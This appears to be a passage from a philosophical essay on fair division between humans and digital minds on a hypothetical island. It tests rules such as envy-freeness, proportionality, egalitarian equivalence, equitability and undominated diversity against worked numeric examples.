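Greaves and Lederman think Makena doesn't need amnesia and can prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena. They recall John Perry's story of noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that he was the one doing it. He stopped because he came to think that *he himself* was making a mess, which is different from thinking that John Perry was. Preferences can be about oneself in the same way. People can also prefer things that they know aren't so, as when a sick person would prefer to be well.

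This seems to answer the worry about survival, if we ask each party only which life they would rather be living and don't mention an exchange. But we still have to decide when in their lives to ask. Greaves and Lederman note that people's basic preferences can change during their lives, and that nobody has a good account of which ones we should use to assess the life as a whole. The problem would be acute for a digital mind whose makers revised its values every month.

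### Judges who have lived both lives

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that if all or nearly all the people who know two pleasures well prefer one of them, that one is more valuable. By the same reasoning, the best judge of whether a human or a digital life is better might be somebody who had lived both.

Suppose a fifty-year-old woman has her brain scanned, and a simulation with her memories and character carries on from there. The simulation remembers tending an orchard and now knows what it is like to run on a processor. It can compare the two parts of what it regards as one life, so it doesn't need to decide how many of its own points equal one of somebody else's.

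A digital mind that used to be human would know more about how the two lives compare than anyone who has lived only one of them. But its digital life may be very different from that of a mind that never had a body. Its tastes may also have changed, so if it says it prefers being digital, we don't know whether digital life is better or whether it has come to like what it has.

Suppose ten people could spend a year as digital minds and then return to human life with their memories of that year. If they preferred digital life both during the year and afterwards, that would be decent evidence in its favour. If they always preferred whichever life they were living at the time, that would mainly show that minds become attached to their circumstances. Volunteers, however, might be unusually keen on digital life from the start.

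Even good judges could compare two lives only if one mind could live both. A theorem-prover that spent a year in a robot body might learn something about orchards, but it wouldn't learn what the human's children mean to her. Giving it her feelings for them would again raise doubt about whether it was still the same mind.

### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp (1997), in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, describes a choice for which it would be very hard to find a judge. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, which Crisp compares to floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like.

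A digital mind could have a life like the oyster's, running on very little compute for a million years and feeling faintly pleased throughout. Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and this mind gets 1. Haydn's total over his 77 years is 77,000, which the mind passes after 77,000 years. If well-being is the sum of a life's pleasure, Haydn ends up worse off and has a complaint under the well-being reading. But he might refuse to swap lives with the mind however long it lived, and then he would have no complaint under the switching reading.

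Many people would agree with Haydn about the swap, but philosophers disagree about which life is better. J. M. E. McTaggart accepted that a long enough life of oyster-like pleasure would be better than a rich human one. Kraut (2024) replies that enough distinctively human goods are better than any amount of what an oyster can have. He thinks McTaggart overlooked this, and that Plato and Aristotle would have readily accepted that some goods are of a higher order than others.

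In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders finds a less extreme view in Mill. Quality and quantity both matter and can be traded off against each other, as when choosing wine. On this view, a high quality of pleasure can make up for a large shortfall in quantity, but not for every possible shortfall.

Kraut's view could make some comparisons between kinds very easy, perhaps too easy. A human who thought that love and friendship belonged to a higher order than anything in a digital life would conclude that no digital mind could be better off than she was. A digital mind might think the same of theorems and orchards, and by the same principle conclude that no human could be better off than it was. To settle the dispute, they would have to agree about which goods are higher, and Mill's judges could help only if some of them had known both kinds of good.

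### Extended preferences

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi thought such comparisons could come from people's preferences. Arrow used the term *extended sympathy* for judgements that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another. Harsanyi relied on *extended preferences*, which rank positions that include a person's values as well as their situation. For example, someone might prefer being an orchard-loving human with 10 hectares to being a theorem-loving digital mind with 0.1 units of compute.

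The dilemma would be much less serious if everyone had the same extended preferences, because the shared ranking would show who was better off and nobody would have to set an exchange rate. Arrow and Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences would be the same if the descriptions were complete enough. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, quotes Arrow's proposal to count "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate" among a person's goods. Harsanyi argued from psychology that people's tastes differ because of causes such as their genes and upbringing, so the differences should disappear if the description of each life includes all these causes.

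Broome shows where the argument from causes goes wrong. In his example, your liking for comfort over excitement grows with age. If *c* is comfort, *e* is excitement and *t* is your age, the following formula can represent your preferences:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

So can this one, which is the first formula multiplied by 100/t:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, both formulas rank every combination of comfort and excitement in the same order. If you have 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and the logarithms are to base 10, U rises from 1.25 at age 25 to 1.5 at age 50, while V falls from 5 to 3. Neither change shows whether you would rather be 25 or 50, because age is a *cause* of your preferences here and the formulas don't measure how you feel about age itself.

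Broome says he would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, and he expects an adviser would say the opposite. Explaining how they came by these preferences wouldn't remove the disagreement, because Broome would still value knowledge. In the same way, we could work out from a complete theory of how brains and training produce preferences what the human and the digital mind each want, but not which of them it is better to be.

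Greaves and Lederman show how attempts to combine different extended preferences into a single ranking of who is better off can fail. To apply their argument to the island, suppose the human and the digital mind could each be either a gardener or a mathematician. The human cares mostly about gardens and the digital mind mostly about mathematics. They agree that a digital gardener is better off than a human one, because it can watch its trees grow for centuries, and that a human mathematician is better off than a digital one, because she is awake for more of the day.

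| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's ranking | digital gardener | human gardener | human mathematician | digital mathematician |
| The digital mind's ranking | human mathematician | digital mathematician | digital gardener | human gardener |

Each ranking is consistent. Now add two plausible rules. Each party's own preferences decide which of its possible lives is better for it, and when everyone prefers one position to another, that position is better. It follows that:

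1. Being the human gardener is better than being the human mathematician, because the human prefers it for herself.
2. Being the human mathematician is better than being the digital mathematician, because both parties think so.
3. Being the digital mathematician is better than being the digital gardener, because the digital mind prefers it for itself.
4. Being the digital gardener is better than being the human gardener, because both parties think so.

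The ranking has gone round in a circle.

This would not happen if each party had to accept the other's preferences about the other's own life. The human would then have to agree that mathematics was better than gardening for the digital mind. But Greaves and Lederman find nothing in ordinary standards of information or rationality that would make her agree. She can understand the digital mind's values completely and still think that, in its place, she would be better off as a gardener.

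Greaves and Lederman conclude that the approach faces a trilemma. Without this requirement, it may have to override what people want for their own lives. One could defend the requirement by holding that rational, fully informed people never have preferences that go against the facts about what is better. But then two lives are comparable only if no such person ranks them the other way, and in a large population somebody nearly always will. A single person who regarded education as a curse might prevent us from saying that more education makes a life better. The third option is to tie preferences and the facts about what is better so closely together that neither has an independent basis, which they consider deeply unattractive.

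The envy test avoids part of this problem because it uses each party's ranking separately instead of combining them. It also avoids the related difficulty in *Aggregating extended preferences* (Lederman and Greaves, 2017), which resembles Arrow's proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But if we use the rankings separately, we are again asking whether each party would switch lives with the other. Neither the human gardener nor the digital mathematician wants to be the other, so the test is passed.

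### Rough comparisons

Matthew Adler's account of extended preferences may suit the envy test better. As Greaves and Lederman describe it, when Makena "prefers" her own position to Laurence's, she is judging that she is better off than he is. They object that this gives up the attempt to derive well-being from preferences alone. The envy test does not require that derivation, so its defenders can accept Adler's account and ask each party for an honest judgement. But they would then have to admit that the test relies on comparisons of well-being, including between very different minds.

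These comparisons don't have to be exact. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) develops a model in which we can compare some states of different minds but must leave other pairs unranked. Suppose the human and the digital mind agree only that *k* lies between 1 and 5, and the human still rates her life at 70. If the digital mind rates its own life below 14, it is worse off than she is for every value of *k* in that range, because 5 × 14 is 70. If it rates its life above 70, it is better off for every value.

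The test could then reject a division that left the digital mind with almost nothing, even though neither party wanted to switch. With a rating of 40, the digital mind's life is worth between 40 and 200 of the human's points, so neither can show that the other is better off. The oyster-like mind would be harder to compare with the human, because people who disagree about whether a million years of faint pleasure can outweigh Haydn's life won't agree on any useful range for *k*.

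## Other fairness tests applied to the same case

Comparing whole lives requires a scale that humans and digital minds may never agree on. Most of the other tests economists have for a fair division don't need such a scale, so one could go back to comparing land and compute and look for a better test than envy.

On the island, 100 humans hold 10 hectares each and 900 digital minds hold 10 units of compute each, which uses up all 1,000 hectares and 9,000 units. This division passes the envy test, but so does one that gives each digital mind 0.1 units. Another test would improve on the envy test if it rejected the 0.1-unit division, or if it accepted the 10-unit division for a reason that didn't apply equally well to the 0.1-unit one.

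### Proportionality

Proportionality compares each party's bundle with an equal part of everything there is to divide. If *n* parties share a total stock Ω, a division is proportional when

x_i ≽_i Ω ÷ n, for every party i.

A thousandth of the island is 1 hectare and 9 units of compute. The division passes because each human cares only about land and has 10 hectares, while each digital mind cares only about compute and has 10 units. A division that gave each digital mind 0.1 units of the 9,000 available would fail, which makes the test an improvement on the envy test.

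However, proportionality protects the two kinds unequally. It guarantees a digital mind 90% of the 10 units it now has, but a human only 10% of her land, because it divides each good by the whole population, including those who have no use for it. If another 9,000 humans arrived, a digital mind's guaranteed minimum would fall from 9 units to 0.9, even though none of the newcomers wanted compute.

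Proportionality also allows great inequality within a kind. If 99 humans have 1 hectare each and the hundredth has 901, every human still has at least a thousandth of the land. Thomson, who calls proportionality the equal-division lower bound, notes that it can treat people with identical preferences differently, which the envy test never does. Another test in his survey compares each party's bundle with the average of what the others hold. It doesn't help the 99 humans either, because each has 1 hectare and the other 999 parties hold 999 hectares, also an average of 1 each.

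A stronger test, the *equal-division core*, rules this out. It starts from an equal split of the island, with 1 hectare and 9 units for everyone. A division fails if some group could pool its members' equal parts and share them out so that at least one member did better than under the division and none did worse. One human and nine digital minds could pool 10 hectares and 90 units, enough to give her 10 hectares and each of them 10 units. If a division gave any human less than 10 hectares, she could join the nine digital minds with the least compute. The division gives those nine at most 90 units in total, so she would gain and none of them would lose. The same reasoning applies to a digital mind with less than 10 units, so the only division that passes gives each human 10 hectares and each digital mind 10 units.

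Humans and digital minds could reach the actual division by trading from equal shares. Each digital mind would swap its hectare for one unit of compute, and each human would take the other side of nine such swaps. This is a better argument for the division than the absence of envy, because it shows how equals could have arrived at it.

But the same story applies to an island with only 90 units of compute. Everyone starts with 1 hectare and 0.09 units, and each digital mind swaps its hectare for another 0.01 units, for a total of 0.1.

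### Egalitarian equivalence

Pazner and Schmeidler, who discovered that efficiency and the absence of envy can conflict when people differ in skill, proposed another test in 1978. A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is a single reference bundle that every party finds exactly as good as its own. Each party is then as well off, by its own judgment, as it would be if they all held identical bundles.

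On the island, a bundle of 10 hectares and 10 units of compute can serve as the reference bundle. A human finds it as good as her own 10 hectares, because the compute adds nothing for her, and a digital mind finds it as good as its own 10 units. Giving everyone this bundle would take 10,000 hectares and 10,000 units, more than the island has. Some critics object to using a bundle that not everyone could have. Thomson replies that theories of fairness often judge real outcomes by comparing them with hypothetical ones, and this reply seems reasonable.

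A suitable reference bundle is too easy to find in this case. If each human has *l* hectares and each digital mind has *c* units, a bundle of *l* hectares and *c* units works, whatever the two amounts are. Exactly the same divisions therefore satisfy egalitarian equivalence and the envy test here. Egalitarian equivalence can do worse in other settings, where, according to Thomson, an efficient division can satisfy it even if one party holds the entire stock.

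One remedy is to require the reference bundle to be a fixed fraction *t* of the total stock of each good, or 1,000*t* hectares and 9,000*t* units. Each human must then have 1,000*t* hectares and each digital mind 9,000*t* units. There is enough land if *t* is at most 1/100, and enough compute if *t* is at most 1/900, so compute runs out first. At *t* = 1/900, each digital mind has 10 units and each human has about 1.11 hectares. Everyone has 1/900 of the total stock of the good they want, and about 889 hectares go unused.

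The actual division fails this version of the test, because a human has 1/100 of the land and a digital mind has 1/900 of the compute. No efficient division passes. Thomson reports a theorem that an efficient division that passes always exists, but it assumes that everyone wants more of every good, and digital minds don't want land.

Suppose each group values the other's resource very slightly, so that a digital mind values a hectare at a hundredth of a unit of compute and a human values a unit of compute at a hundredth of a hectare. The theorem now applies, and an efficient division passes the test. It gives each human about 1.2 hectares and leaves the digital minds with about 879 hectares, which all 900 of them together value at less than 9 units of compute. This division is efficient only because the humans have nothing to trade for that land.

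A sensible divider would give the idle land to the humans. This restores each human's 10 hectares, but the reference bundle is once again freely chosen.

### Equitability

Equitability requires every party to get the same value from its bundle. If v_i(x_i) is the value of party i's bundle to that party, a division is equitable when

v_i(x_i) = v_j(x_j), for every pair of parties i and j.

The envy test compares the values one party places on two bundles, while equitability compares the values different parties place on their own bundles. Equitability can therefore reveal an inequality between humans and digital minds that don't want each other's goods, but it requires a common unit for measuring both parties' values.

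Computer scientists often measure each party's share as a percentage of the value that party places on the whole stock. By this measure a human has 1% and a digital mind has about 0.11%, so the human's share is nine times as large. Equalising the percentages would require giving each human about 1.11 hectares and leaving 889 hectares idle, as under the fixed-fraction version of egalitarian equivalence.

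I doubt that anyone should object to this inequality, which arises only because there are nine times as many digital minds as humans. If half of the digital minds left and took their compute with them, each remaining digital mind would still have 10 units, which would be 0.22% of the remaining 4,500. That mind's score would double, though it could do no more than before.

Other units give other answers. Suppose a human needs 2 hectares to feed herself, and a digital mind needs 1 unit to run continuously.

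| Unit of value | Human with 10 hectares | Digital mind with 10 units | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the total stock | 1% | 0.11% | the human |
| Multiple of the average for one's own kind | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Multiple of what one needs | 5 | 10 | the digital mind |

The measure based on need is the most useful of the three. Whether the island has 9,000 units or only 90, 0.1 units gives a digital mind a tenth of what it needs and a human five times what she needs. But a human and a digital mind that each have five times what they need may not be equally well off, and claiming that they are requires comparing well-being across kinds.

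### Undominated diversity

Another group of tests adds bodies and abilities to the bundle, as the extended envy test does, but consults everybody about each comparison. Van Parijs (1990), in *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity*, developed one of these from an idea of the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman. An endowment here is everything a party has, both its external goods and its body and abilities. One endowment *dominates* another if every member of society prefers it. A division fails if there are parties i and j such that

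(x_j, y_j) ≻_k (x_i, y_i), for every party k,

where ≻_k means "is better than, in k's judgement". Party i is then due compensation, but only until one member of society no longer prefers j's endowment.

Suppose only the 100 humans live on the island, and one of them is blind. All of them would rather be sighted with 10 hectares than blind with 10 hectares, so she has a claim to extra land. When they consider how much extra land would make up for blindness, their answers range from 3 to 30 hectares, and hers is 12. The extended envy test requires her to have 12 hectares more than a sighted person. Undominated diversity requires only 3 more, because at that point one human no longer thinks she is worse off.

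Van Parijs limits compensation for several reasons. *Balancing Choice and Circumstance*, a doctoral thesis, explains his objection that Dworkin's hypothetical insurance could give two people with the same abilities different compensation merely because their tastes differ. He also wants to separate people with real disabilities from people who would simply like more talent. In his book *Real Freedom for All* (1995), compensation comes before an unconditional basic income, so whatever society doesn't spend on compensation can raise that income. He expects few people to qualify for compensation. *Resource Egalitarianism and the Limits to Basic Income* (Williams 1999) quotes a passage in which he says that diversity makes dominance less frequent.

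Digital minds would add a great deal of diversity. Compare a human who has 10 hectares with a digital mind that has 0.1 units of compute. The human's endowment does not dominate the digital mind's if even one human would rather live as that digital mind, or one digital mind would rather stay as it is than have a human body. Among 1,000 parties on the island, at least one will almost certainly have such a preference. The test would then be met between humans and digital minds, and this may be true however little compute the digital minds have.

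### A veto on other people's claims

The arrival of digital minds would also affect claims between humans. Suppose one of the 900 cares only about theorems and thinks it could prove them just as well in a blind human body as in a sighted one. It is indifferent between the two endowments, so not everybody prefers the sighted one. The blind woman therefore loses her claim to even 3 extra hectares, although nothing about her, her neighbours or the land has changed.

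If the digital mind can't tell what seeing would be worth to it, it has a preference gap, so it doesn't prefer the sighted endowment. That would defeat her claim just as well as a considered view.

Van Parijs describes undominated diversity as a condition of "potential envy-freedom". The blind woman does envy her sighted neighbours, but she passes the test because she wouldn't envy them if she had somebody else's preferences, and the test doesn't require that person to be anything like her.

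Van Parijs has considered a similar case, in which a religious sect regards severe disability as a blessing. He would count a preference only if the person holding it really understands the disadvantages of the condition, and if the wider public can make sense of the preference. These conditions would exclude the preferences of a digital mind that knew nothing about sight, but might not exclude those of one that had learned from thousands of blind people's accounts of their lives, or had worked with a camera and then without one. Such a mind could understand the disadvantages of blindness for humans and still not mind being unable to see.

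The condition about the wider public could even work against the blind woman. Nine-tenths of the island's public are digital minds, and most of them may find indifference to sight easier to understand than a fear of losing it.

A related problem is that some deaf people don't regard deafness as a loss. Van Parijs accepts that their judgement defeats all deaf people's claims to compensation, including the claims of those who want it. This is harsh, but the deaf people who make that judgement at least live with the condition themselves, whereas the theorem-prover will never face a blind person's difficulties, such as crossing a road without seeing the traffic.

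His other qualification doesn't help her, because it can only reduce what a claimant gets. According to the thesis, he would not allow a "massive" loss to others for the sake of an "imperceptible" improvement in someone's endowment.

The obvious fix is to let only humans judge claims between humans. That would restore the blind woman's 3 hectares, but it does not settle who should judge claims between a human and a digital mind. If both humans and digital minds judge them, those claims will nearly always fail. It is also unclear which group a simulation of a human brain would belong to, since it might remember being able to see.

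Others have found undominated diversity too weak, in work that does not consider digital minds. Williams argues that Van Parijs has not ruled out a more restrictive principle for correcting inequalities in personal resources, one that would leave less for basic income. *Real Freedom for All Revisited* (2017) keeps Van Parijs's commitment to the highest sustainable basic income but disputes his use of undominated diversity to decide who gets compensation.

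### Counting observers

A division fails the extended envy test if any party complains, but it fails undominated diversity only if every party agrees with a complaint. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto propose a rule between these extremes. They count how many parties, including the one complaining, agree that its position is worse than another's. A division has *α-equity* if no complaint has the support of α parties. α-equity is equivalent to the extended envy test when α = 1 and to undominated diversity when α is the total number of parties. Their rule selects the efficient divisions that satisfy α-equity for the lowest possible α.

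In their example, three people share 10 units of money. The second has an ability of 3, and the other two have an ability of 1. They score a position as follows:

| Person | Score for a position | Extra money that makes up for the lower ability |
|---|---|---|
| First | money + ability | 2 units |
| Second | 2 × money + ability | 1 unit |
| Third | 3 × money + ability | 2/3 of a unit |

The first and third people get equal amounts because they have the same ability. Let *g* be how many more units each of them gets than the second person. The first person envies the second unless *g* is at least 2, and the second envies the first if *g* is more than 1, so no division is free of envy. If a complaint needs two supporters, only *g* = 1 works, which gives the three people 11/3, 8/3 and 11/3 units. If a complaint needs the support of all three people, any *g* from 2/3 to 2 works.

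This rule handles the single indifferent digital mind better. When an efficient, envy-free division exists, the rule selects it, and the blind woman then gets her full 12 hectares whatever the theorem-prover thinks.

When envy is unavoidable, though, the result depends on how many humans and digital minds there are. In the earlier case, a human thinks a digital body is worth 3 extra units of electricity, while a digital mind thinks a human body is worth 2. Suppose all 100 humans and all 900 digital minds feel this way and share 3,000 units. If each human gets 3 units more than each digital mind, no human complains, but all 900 digital minds think they are worse off. If each digital mind gets 2 units more than each human, only the 100 humans complain. The rule therefore gives each digital mind 3.2 units and each human 1.2.

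With 900 humans and 100 digital minds, the rule would give each human 3.3 units and each digital mind 0.3. The larger group gets everything it asks for, and the smaller group gets no compensation. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto developed the rule for individuals with varied opinions, and it produces a compromise among them. If all humans hold one opinion and all digital minds hold another, the rule works like a majority vote, and digital minds that can copy themselves could easily form the majority.

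On the island with 900 digital minds, a complaint now needs 101 supporters to count. If no digital mind cares about sight, the blind woman's complaint has at most 100 supporters, so the rule no longer requires anyone to compensate her.

### Multiplying the compute

Most of the tests that compare only land and compute have the same limitation. Multiplying the island's stock of compute and every digital mind's share of it by the same positive number *s* does not change the verdict of any test that relies only on how each party ranks bundles made from the shares and the stock.

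1. Humans rank bundles by land, which hasn't changed, so they rank any two bundles as they did before.
2. A digital mind prefers *b* units to *b'* units exactly when it prefers *s* × *b* to *s* × *b'*, so it does too.
3. A thousandth of the new stock is the old thousandth with its compute multiplied by *s*. The same is true of anything else that these tests form by swapping, adding or averaging shares. If a test uses a reference bundle, multiplying the compute in that bundle by *s* gives one that serves equally well.
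4. Every comparison in the test therefore comes out as before, and so does the verdict.

With *s* = 1/100, an island's 9,000 units become 90, and a digital mind's share falls from 10 units to 0.1. Every test gives the same verdict in the second and last columns below.

| Test | 10 units each, 9,000 exist | 0.1 units each, 9,000 exist | 0.1 units each, 90 exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy test | passes | passes | passes |
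| Proportionality | passes | fails | passes |
| Equal-division core | passes | fails | passes |
| Egalitarian equivalence, any reference | passes | passes | passes |
| Egalitarian equivalence, fixed fraction | fails | fails | fails |
| Equitability, by percentage of the stock | fails | fails | fails |

Equitability uses numbers as well as rankings, but if a share is measured as a percentage of the stock, that number also stays the same when the share and the stock shrink together. The number would fall if a digital mind's share were measured as a multiple of what it needs.

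The argument also applies to finer versions of the envy test. Thomson describes one that measures how far a party is from envy by how much another's bundle would have to grow before the party found it as good as its own. No amount of extra land would make a human's bundle as good to a digital mind as its own, whether the digital mind has 10 units of its own resource or 0.1.

These tests ignore changes of measuring unit, which is desirable because measuring land in acres instead of hectares shouldn't make a fair division unfair. But they also treat a real hundredfold shortage of compute as if it were a change of unit. Thomson limits his survey to tests that use rankings because they avoid difficult comparisons of well-being, though he accepts that people's judgements about distribution often rely on such comparisons.

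A defender of these tests could challenge any of the argument's several assumptions. One is that a digital mind always wants more compute. Suppose instead that no digital mind has any use for more than 1 unit, and that half of them have 2 units while the others have 1. Then nobody envies anybody, but if we divide each mind's compute by ten, those with 0.1 units envy those with 0.2.

It also assumes that compute isn't linked to anything else, either by a shared good such as electricity or by a market such as the trading ship. Some rankings of shared goods do stay the same under the multiplication. Owen scored *a* hectares of pasture and *b* of woodland at a^0.4 × b^0.6, so multiplying all the woodland by *s* multiplies every score by s^0.6 and leaves his ranking unchanged. He can still envy Ruth, so unchanged verdicts don't by themselves make a test trivial.

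Tests that include bodies in the comparison can detect a shortage of compute, because the shortage leaves the human body unchanged. The theorem-prover that envied humans when it had less than 2/3 of a unit of compute would still envy them if the island had no more to provide. But such a test requires each party to judge a kind of existence different from its own.

Finally, the argument assumes that the stock of compute shrinks when the digital minds' shares do. When somebody locks the compute away, the stock is still 9,000 units, and proportionality fails. Proportionality would also fail if the test counted compute that the survivors could have built but didn't. Suppose they could have built 9,000 units but built only 90 and kept the rest of the island for houses. A thousandth of 9,000 units is 9, and a digital mind has only 0.1.
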